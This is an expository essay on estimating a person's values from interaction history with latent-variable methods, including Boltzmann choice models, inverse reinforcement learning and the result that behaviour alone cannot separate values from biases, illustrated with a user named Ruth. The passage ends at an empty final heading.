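# Inferring current and aspirational values from interaction history: latent-variable methods and their assumptions

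## What current and aspirational values are, and what it means to infer them

A recommender system, tutoring program or AI assistant that serves the same person for months accumulates a long record of that person's clicks, ratings, corrections and conversation. The record does not contain the person's values, so anyone who wants the system to act on those values has to estimate them. Latent-variable methods do this statistically. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from its effects on what they do observe. The textbook case is general intelligence, which is estimated from test scores. Here the latent variable is what a person cares about, and the observed effects are that person's words and actions.

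Suppose a user, Ruth, watches short video clips for about an hour most evenings. She has also saved about forty lectures without opening any, and in the spring she told her assistant that she wants to become a serious reader. The assistant could recommend more clips tonight based on her viewing, a lecture based on her saved list, or a book based on what she said. Better statistics will not settle which to recommend until someone decides what counts as Ruth's values. The vocabulary for that decision comes from economics and philosophy.

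### Revealed, stated and second-order preferences

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the ranking always belongs to a person or group, which distinguishes it from a claim that one thing is simply better. A value is something a person cares about, such as learning or rest, and one value can explain many preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so even a complete ranking of a person's options would miss much of what they care about.

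Economists who infer preferences from choices call them revealed preferences. In the simplest version, Ruth finds X at least as good as Y if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. By this standard, she clearly prefers clips to lectures. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way, without any reference to mental states. According to the Encyclopedia, most economists never went that far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that preferences are also inferred from choices in machine learning, both in recommender systems and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

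The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that choices alone cannot show what a person values. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, illustrates the point with a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack, but looks the same to an onlooker either way. Sen proposed consulting other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

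Those other sources supply stated preferences, which people report when asked or volunteer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a report can be treated either as one more piece of behaviour (Ruth typed some words) or as testimony from the only person with direct access to Ruth's mind. A modeller has to choose between these readings. The first requires a separate explanation of why people type such things to an assistant, while the second makes Ruth's sentence close to a measurement of the hidden quantity.

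Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that testimony may be dishonest and that the phrasing of a question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and call elicitation itself an intervention, since people often form a preference only when asked. If the assistant had asked Ruth about her goals for the year, the question might have strengthened her wish to be a reader, or even created it.

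Her wish also has a different structure from a wish to read tonight. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. Some second-order desires are for desires the person doesn't want to act on. A physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt cared more about what he called second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. His example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work.

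Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a pair of addicts who both give in every time. One hates his addiction and sides with his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires ought to win. A log of doses would look the same for both men, but the unwilling addict struggles, and that struggle can show in other behavior. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them through the final weeks, even without an incentive. A person with no second-order volition about phone use would have little reason to set such limits.

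Observing Ruth for longer will not show which of her desires has authority, because that depends on a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value and what counts as their mistake. Brown comes close to saying that second-order desires are the person's real values. Course notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College raise two questions about this view: why stop at the second order rather than the third or fourth, and might some people be freer if they followed the first-order desires they disown? Suppose Ruth took her contempt for clips from a snobbish friend, and the hour she spends watching them is the only one she enjoys all day. Franklin and colleagues allow for cases like this. They say that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, and that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one.

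### Unmet ideals and values being acquired

Current values are what a person or group cares about now, including what they endorse but fail to act on. Aspirational values are what they want to live by but do not yet. The two overlap in unmet ideals, which are values that someone already understands and endorses but does not act on. If Ruth took evening classes for years and knows exactly what a good lecture does for her, but opens the clips anyway, then learning from lectures is both a current and an aspirational value for her.

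Ruth's wish to become a serious reader may be different. Suppose she has never finished a long novel and cannot say what serious readers get from one, but would like to be someone who gets it. She is trying to acquire a value that she only partly grasps, a process for which the philosopher Agnes Callard reserves the word "aspiration". Frankfurt's scheme fits this case less well than it fits the unmet ideal. He argued that nobody can coherently want a desire to move them to action unless they already have that desire; a man who wants his love of work to win must already want to work. Ruth seems to want to be governed by a desire she does not fully have. In a footnote, Frankfurt described a similar case, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves them, without knowing what that is. He left open whether it was a genuine counterexample.

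The distinction matters for estimation because an unmet ideal already exists, even if behaviour reflects it poorly, while part of a value still being acquired does not yet exist to be estimated.

Many authors use "aspirational" only for unmet ideals. Brown, for instance, calls an account of authenticity aspirational when it identifies a person with second-order desires that may fail to direct their will. Research on "ideal preferences" studies the same thing and gives some reason to think that unmet ideals can be measured. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from people's inclinations to read other articles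 now or save them for later.

In the main experiment, with 6,488 new participants, models recommended to some people the article they were predicted to actually want most, and to others the one they were predicted to ideally want most. When the two recommendations differed, people chose to read the "ideal" article less often (40 percent against 52) and enjoyed it less, but felt better off for having read it (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale). Ruth's nightly clips roughly correspond to what she actually wants, and her saved lectures to what she ideally wants. However, participants interpreted "ideally" for themselves in a question about a single article, and ideally wanting to read an article is a much smaller aspiration than wanting to become a different sort of person.

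In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) followed 4,474 customers of an Australian DVD rental company over four months and 101,545 rentals. Customers could keep three discs for as long as they liked. The same customer held "should" films, such as documentaries, longer than "want" films, such as action pictures, and was slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order when the "should" film had arrived first. The gap between should and want films narrowed as customers gained experience, which Milkman and colleagues take as evidence that the delay was an error people learn to correct rather than a sensible viewing strategy. However, the "should" scores came from 145 American volunteers, and nobody asked the Australian customers which films they themselves endorsed watching. The study therefore shows that people put off films that other people consider improving,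 and treating those films as the customers' own unmet ideals requires a further assumption.

### The evidence a system holds

Six kinds of evidence turn up in most interaction records. None has a fixed meaning apart from its circumstances.

| Evidence | An example from Ruth's record | Context that can change its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Choices among shown options | She opens a clip and passes over a lecture | What else was on the screen, and in what order |
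| Ratings | She gives a clip five stars | Whether she rated it at midnight or the next morning |
| Comparisons | She picks one of two reading plans | Whether she would have wanted either |
| Edits | She cuts a list of ten books to two | Whether she disliked the other eight or lacked the time |
| Return visits | She comes back to the clips every evening | Habit, notifications, the lack of anything else to do |
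| Conversation | She says she wants to become a serious reader | Who asked, how, and what she thought the answer was for |

Brown shows that one event can be interpreted in very different ways. A user scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. They may like such videos and want more. The video may have only caught their eye, and they may be indifferent to it, or think it a waste of time and wish they had seen the skipped one or neither. They may have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because their spouse had started talking to them. Platforms give such signals fixed weights whatever the reason behind them. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted like counts for 1, a comment for 3 and a share for 10. A share made in disgust presumably counts for as much as one made in admiration.

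Choices also depend on beliefs. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) starts from the observation that films are experience goods, so people choose a film by how much they expect to like it. Two people who would end up liking it equally may have different expectations. If Ruth skips the lectures because she wrongly expects them to be dull, her choice doesn't show how much she cares about learning.

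The meaning of a choice can depend on what other options were available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take the same apple if there were also an orange. Her taste in fruit is the same in both cases, but a model that recorded only whether she took the apple would classify her choices as inconsistent.

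Users also know that their behavior is being recorded. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes people who change what they click on to influence what the algorithm shows them later, and mentions tutorials that teach the public to "train" their feeds. Ruth might skip a clip she would have enjoyed because she wants to see fewer like it next week. The skip is poor evidence of her taste, but a system that accounts for this possibility can use it as fairly good evidence of her second-order desires.

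Choice bias is anything other than a person's values that influences their choices, such as temptation, habit, false belief, or the layout of the options. Every item in Ruth's record reflects both her values and choice bias.

### Estimating what nobody can see

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that treats preferences as latent. It uses the same five dimensions for all users but assumes that preferences on them vary from person to person, depend on context and may change. The assistant first learns from conversations with users simulated by a language model and then adapts to the real user, so it would have expectations about Ruth before she had done anything.

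Statisticians call such starting expectations a prior. For example, a friend rolls a red die and a blue die behind a screen and calls out only the total, which is nine. The two faces are the latent variables. The prior is the probability given to each possible pair before the call, which is 1/36 for each of the 36 pairs if the dice are fair. The likelihood is the probability of hearing "nine" if a given pair were the true one. It is 1 for the four pairs that add up to nine (3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, 6 and 3) and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results so that they sum to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after taking the data into account. Each of the four pairs now has probability 1/4, so the chance that the red die shows a six is 25 percent.

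Now suppose the listener believes that the red die is loaded, landing on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. The same call of "nine" then gives a posterior of 62.5 percent for a red six. Hearing the friend repeat "nine" would not change either listener's estimate.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under the model's assumptions. Here the total of the two dice is identifiable, but the value of the red die is not. An exception is a call of "twelve", which would determine both dice. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) accordingly argues that identification depends on the data as well as on the model.

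The manual for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, has a version without the luck. In Stan's *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, each observation is a noisy measurement of the sum of two unknown numbers:

y ~ Normal(a + b, σ)

The probability of the data depends only on the sum of a and b, so more observations narrow down the sum but not how it is divided between them. A textbook chapter on the same model, *Unidentified*, points out that a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) will still produce a single-peaked posterior for each number. The software therefore prints an estimate for a, with a margin of error, that looks just like an estimate the data support. One way to check is to rerun the analysis with a different prior and see whether the estimate changes.

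Let a be how much Ruth values the clips and b the combined pull of habit and layout. In the simplest model, her viewing depends on a + b. Another year of evening viewing data would give a very precise estimate of that sum, but separating the two terms takes a different kind of evidence, such as an observation that depends on a alone. Asking Ruth on a quiet morning how much she would miss the clips might provide it, but only if we assume that her answer depends on a and not on b.

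## From choices to a hidden value: the choice model and Bayesian updating

A system that records Ruth's clicks can learn about her values only through a choice model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each action for given values and circumstances. Most of the literature uses the same rule. It assigns each option a utility, which is a number for how much the person values that option, and makes the probability of picking option i proportional to exp(β × uᵢ):

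P(i) = exp(β·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·uⱼ)

The sum runs over all available options. Researchers call a person who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form. Such a person sometimes picks a worse option by mistake, but picks better options more often.

The parameter β sets how often a person picks the option with the highest utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to picking that option every time. If Ruth values a clip one unit more than a lecture, she picks the clip 62 percent of the time at β = 0.5, 73 percent at β = 1 and 88 percent at β = 2.

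With only two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_clip − u_lecture)))

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as the predominant way to learn from comparisons. AI developers use it to train reward models, which assign numerical scores to an AI system's outputs, either for people in general or for a single user.

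The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probabilities. Ruth's choices can therefore show whether she values clips more than lectures, but not whether she values clips at all. When β is unknown, the scale of the utilities is also arbitrary, because doubling every utility and halving β gives the same probabilities. A user with a large difference who chooses erratically can have the same choice probabilities as one with a small difference who chooses carefully, which makes it hard to compare how much two people care.

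A single choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. The Boltzmann rule infers strength from how often a person picks the option they value less. If Ruth picks the clip 73 percent of the time, the gap in value is one unit (at β = 1), and if she picks it every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times as additional evidence, since people often answer faster when they feel strongly. They compare times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, their method matched the standard Bradley-Terry fit with 61 to 83 percent of the data, though the simulations were designed so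 that response times depended on preference strength.

### Updating on ten choices

Suppose a clip is worth either one unit more to Ruth than a lecture or one unit less, with equal prior probability, and β = 1. She picks a clip with probability 0.731 under the first hypothesis and 0.269 under the second. Each clip she picks therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e (0.731/0.269, or about 2.72), and each lecture she picks divides them by the same number.

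She then picks seven clips and three lectures. The odds become e⁷ / e³ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1 that she values clips more, a posterior probability of 98 percent. That is a lot of confidence to get from ten clicks, and much of it comes from β:

| Assumed β | Chance of picking the option she values more | Odds for "clips" after seven clips and three lectures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 7 to 1 |
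| 1 | 73% | 55 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | about 3,000 to 1 |

The record by itself gives information only about the product of β and the gap. Here the modeller fixed the gap at one unit by hand, and with that gap, a rate of seven in ten fits best at a β of about 0.85.

In this example, a wrong β changes only the confidence in the favoured hypothesis, but leaving out a choice bias can change which hypothesis is favoured. Suppose the app starts the clip automatically unless Ruth stops it, and this adds one unit to the clip's side of every choice, whatever she values. If she values clips more, she should now pick them 88 percent of the time. If she values lectures more, the bias cancels her preference and she should pick clips half the time. Seven clips in ten choices is slightly more probable under the second hypothesis, so the same choices now favour lectures by about 1.4 to 1. The next section covers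 a proof that behaviour alone cannot determine how much of a choice is due to values and how much to bias.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the ten choices were independent. If Ruth chose one clip and the app played six more while she was on the phone, she made only four choices, one clip and three lectures. Counting only those, the odds are about 7 to 1 that she values lectures more.

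### Comparisons that no set of scores fits

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, attributes cycles to people judging different pairs by different attributes. Ruth might prefer a lecture to a novel because it is shorter, the novel to a documentary because it is better written, and the documentary to the lecture because it looks better. If she follows each preference 70 percent of the time and meets each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts a 50 percent chance of either choice in every pair.

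Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the fitting procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A recommender system decides which pairs its users see, so when the model is wrong, the fitted scores depend partly on the recommender's past decisions.

A good fit is also weaker evidence of an underlying utility than it seems. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winners and losers come independently from two separate sources. An item's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A developer who generates "good" answers with one program and "bad" answers with another gets data of this kind, even though no person's utility helped produce them.

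### From single choices to sequences

People often do things for the sake of what comes later. Ruth may find the first lecture of a course dull but open it anyway because the fifth is wonderful. A model that treats each click separately would infer that she likes dull lectures.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of choices. A reward function gives a number for each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function and an algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Ng and Russell gave the first formal treatment of the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere,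 because every behaviour then earns the same total. They picked the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but nothing in the data supports this rule over another.

Later versions replace optimality with the Boltzmann rule. The probability of an action becomes proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total future reward that the person can expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted. In the Bayesian version, the modeller puts a prior on reward functions R and multiplies in the probability of every observed action a in its situation s:

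P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

This is the clip-and-lecture calculation with more factors. Another version, maximum causal entropy, chooses the most random behaviour that matches the person's record on average in the features the modeller selected, such as minutes watched or lectures finished. It also leads to an exponential rule. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time.

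Choices along a path leave more of the reward undetermined than the arbitrary constant in the two-option case. A modeller can shift reward earlier or later along the path, adjusting for discounting, without changing any choice. Ruth's behaviour may therefore fit a reward for finishing a book just as well as smaller rewards for each chapter.

### Inferring mistakes along with preferences

The Boltzmann rule treats every departure from the best option as random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) attributes some of these departures to false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which it infers jointly with the preferences.

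Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to them now. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, the person prefers to wait for the $110, but changes their mind when day 30 arrives. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee these reversals, from sophisticated people, who foresee them and plan around them.

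The test case is a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. So either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and gave in to temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to make her walk past the donut shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated and have chosen that route to avoid temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

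The algorithm describes each possible person by five things: beliefs, utilities, type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), impatience k, and noise. It starts from a uniform prior over bounded ranges, computes how probable the observed route would be under each combination, and uses this to assign each combination a posterior probability. In one case, a person goes to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and attributes the café trip to noise. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and this probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

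Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same routes. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk, the three most common kinds were also the three that the model rated most probable. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. These results are decent evidence that people don't simply count choices, but weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The margin of error on the 54 percent was seven points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. The share of people who think the walker preferred the café is also a different quantity from the model's probability of 0.59 that she did. There was no right answer to compare with either, because the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human guesses is a priority.

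Evans and colleagues also make a normative assumption when they define "prefers the café" to mean that the café has the higher total utility before discounting. The definition is reasonable, but no walk could confirm it. Someone who thinks that a person's real preference is the one they have at the door of the donut shop would draw the opposite conclusion from the same posterior.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a person's choices can leave much about their rewards undetermined, even when we know how they discount. In one example, a gym membership costs 1 to buy, then requires 16 in effort, then brings a benefit of 30. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so a naive person buys the membership. The next day the plan is worth −16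 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments, even unlimited observations of such people fit multiple reward functions, which imply different optimal behavior under exponential discounting, the only kind that never produces reversals. So even if an assistant knew exactly how impatient Ruth is and whether she is naive or sophisticated, it might still be unable to work out what she would choose if temptation did not reverse her plans.

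### Errors in the model of the person

Every workable choice model leaves out some biases, even if it includes hyperbolic discounting. In an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case where the model omits the bias that drives the behavior. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that she cares about, and she does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, an algorithm that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would do it at once or never. When she finally does it, the algorithm's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because noise is the only remaining explanation for her behavior on all nine days. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

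Errors of this kind do not average out. If Ruth gives in to the clips every evening for the same reason, each evening adds to the evidence that she values them, and after a year the model gives that wrong conclusion a probability close to 1. Checking the model's predictions may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small mistake about how the work leads to it could easily do worse, so a developer who selects for predictive accuracy may keep the model with the wrong goal.

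Testing predictions in new situations, such as when a shortcut to the goal opens up, would expose that particular mistake. It would not help with Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour well in every situation anyone could arrange. People who reject that explanation do so because of what they know about addiction.

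A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose an audiobook is in the catalogue but never appears on Ruth's screen, and the model assumes that it was available each of the seven times she chose a clip. With the same even prior, one-unit gap and β = 1, the odds that she values the clip more than the audiobook come to e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1, although she never turned the audiobook down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors for robots that learn from human demonstrations and corrections, and finds that some kinds do no harm on average while others can be disastrous. A recommender can avoid the simplest of these errors by recording exactly what was on the screen, but that record won't show which options Ruth saw and wrongly believed to be behind a paywall. A model can make a similar mistake by assuming that people know more than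 they do. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes full knowledge infers that the person likes walks.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses mathematically how accurate the choice model has to be. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann rule will find a reward function with the right optimal behaviour even if the person doesn't follow that rule, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A wrong β matters even less, because it leaves the ranking of all possible behaviours intact. But the condition about the best action fails in the cases that matter here, such as when Ruth values lectures more but picks clips seven times in ten.

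Mistakes about discounting are worse. Suppose Ruth gives each evening 0.90 times the weight of the one before, and is exactly undecided about a book that takes one unit of effort tonight and benefits her in 30 evenings. The benefit must then be worth about 24 units to her. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 would put it at less than 5. The same analysis proves that no error in the discount rate, or in the model of how actions lead to outcomes, is small enough to be safe in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

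These worst-case theorems show that the inference goes badly wrong for some reward functions, but not how often real people have such reward functions. The experimental evidence is slightly more encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite tests by Chan and colleagues that covered many biases from behavioural psychology. In those tests, a wrong model of the person led to large errors, but a less wrong one led to smaller errors. That gives some reason to keep improving choice models, even though Skalse and Abate think none will ever be free of misspecification.

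*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes replacing the hand-written choice model with a model trained to go directly from behaviour to reward. Researchers would train it on behaviour from tasks where they already know the reward. If people with a known goal regularly dawdle or take the wrong turning, the model can learn to infer the goal despite this. The method depends on people making the same mistakes in the training tasks as in the rest of their lives. A volunteer told to find a lecture in an app is probably not tempted by the clips the way Ruth is at ten in the evening. Training on Ruth's own evenings would avoid this problem, but somebody would first have to label them with what she really valued.

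### Values about things the system does not represent

All these methods also assume that utility is a function of features the system can describe. For a recommender, these might be a clip's length, topic and creator, and whether Ruth watched to the end. But Ruth may care whether a lecture changed how she thinks, or whether the people in a clip agreed to be filmed. If no feature corresponds to these concerns, fitting can only attribute their influence to the features the system has, and Ruth may appear to like 40-minute videos about history.

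Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why adding features helps only up to a point. People's values concern things like trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. The inputs to a person's values are latent variables in that person's own model of the world. People also want these things to be real. Ruth wants the people in the clip to have actually agreed, and a convincing but false caption would not satisfy her. But her choices can depend only on what she believes. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves low but misses the killings that never made the news, so the system learns that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news.

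Some values cannot be inferred from behaviour at all. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, but his choices cannot reveal this concern because none of them bear on those people's happiness. This would be true even of a perfectly rational person.

Wentworth argues that the problem is more fundamental than the misspecification Steinhardt describes. A designer can improve the system's model of the world but cannot control the person's model, which may contain things that do not exist. For example, someone may sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. A system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while a system with a better model will have nothing in it that corresponds to the ghosts in the person's utility function.

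Abram Demski, replying to *The Pointers Problem*, agreed with the diagnosis but doubted that designers should look for a general way to translate between the two pictures. People already have experience of valuing something and then discovering that it doesn't exist, and they have views about how to revise their ideas when that happens. Demski wants the system to learn those views and revise ideas in the ways people endorse, which may differ from the ways they actually revise them. The translation then becomes another thing to infer about the person, and the distinction between what people do and what they endorse doing applies to their beliefs too.

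## Why behaviour alone cannot determine values

In the autoplay example, the modeller knew how strongly the app favoured clips. Usually nobody knows this. Let g be how much more Ruth values a clip than a lecture, and let b be how much autoplay, habit and layout together add to the clip's side. With β = 1, the probability that she picks the clip is

P(clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b)))

Suppose one modeller thinks that Ruth values clips more than lectures and that nothing biases her choice (g = 1, b = 0). Another thinks that she values lectures more, but that a strong bias towards clips outweighs this (g = −1, b = 2). In both cases g + b = 1, so both modellers predict that she will pick the clip 73 percent of the time. Each choice she makes therefore multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 1 (0.731/0.731 for a clip, 0.269/0.269 for a lecture), so the odds stay the same however many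 choices she makes.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows how such a tie limits accuracy. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, here a clip and a lecture, a procedure that uses only the record will recommend the clip equally often in both. If it recommends the clip 80 percent of the time, it is wrong 80 percent of the time in the world where the lecture would be better for Ruth. No such procedure can get its error rate below 50 percent in both worlds, however long the record. An experiment that changes b could distinguish the two worlds.

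The tie occurs for every possible choice model, not only for those that add g and b.

### Every reward function fits

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's biases and good sense.

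Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the best possible behavioural data: the observer knows the person's whole policy, π, and so can predict every action. The observer must still find the planner, p, and reward function, R, behind that policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

They prove that every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair by letting p be a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. For example, Ruth's behaviour is perfectly consistent with her caring only about gardening, but planning so badly that she opens clips every evening and saves lectures at lunch.

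Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and outputs π | Zero everywhere | She cares about nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
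| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and fails every time |

Any compatible pair (p, R) also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), that predicts exactly the same behaviour. The planner −p does with R what p would do with −R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose Ruth actually values lectures, mostly plans her day around them, and sometimes gives in and watches a clip. In the reversed version, she dislikes lectures, mostly plans her day to get what she dislikes, and sometimes slips and watches a clip she enjoys.

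An assistant that accepts the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Regret is how much less the chosen plan is worth to the person than the best available plan. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. This follows from the symmetry between a reward function R and its negative, −R. Suppose the available plans earn between −10 and 10 under R, and the assistant's plan earns 4. If R is correct, its regret is 6. If −R is correct, the plan earns −4 when another would have earned 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one of them is always 10 or more.

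### Why simplicity does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A simplicity prior gives more probability to explanations with shorter programs. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

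1. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for π.
2. A program for π needs only another short addition to produce any of the degenerate pairs. For example, it might add "ignore the input and output π" and "the reward is always zero".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

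The reversed pair is easier still, since it needs only two minus signs.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Translating an account from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, but that length depends on the two languages and has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, where operations such as negation and searching for a maximum are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but a general definition of a reasonable language is an open problem. A modeller who designs a language to favour the sensible account has built a normative assumption into it.

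An explanation that is only "slightly" longer can be much less probable. In the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten additional bits make it about a thousand times less probable. The proof allows for a difference of that size but doesn't determine whether the sensible pair or its reverse is shorter. In most languages, a program that searches for the largest value is as long as one that searches for the smallest.

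Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs. They point out that a full account of a person must give the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains much of this information, so they need to show that identifying the mistakes takes information that the policy lacks.

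Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with evidence that people judge rationality differently. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any division of Ruth's behaviour into values and mistakes would therefore reflect who made it, and even what that person had recently heard. These studies are good evidence that the division involves choices, but weaker evidence that it is very complex. A hundred independent yes-or-no choices take only a hundred bits to record, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate how many choices the division involves. They call the claim that it is very complex a conjecture, and their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the reversed pair is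 about as simple as the sensible one either way.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs in the table, but probably not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

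### Normative assumptions

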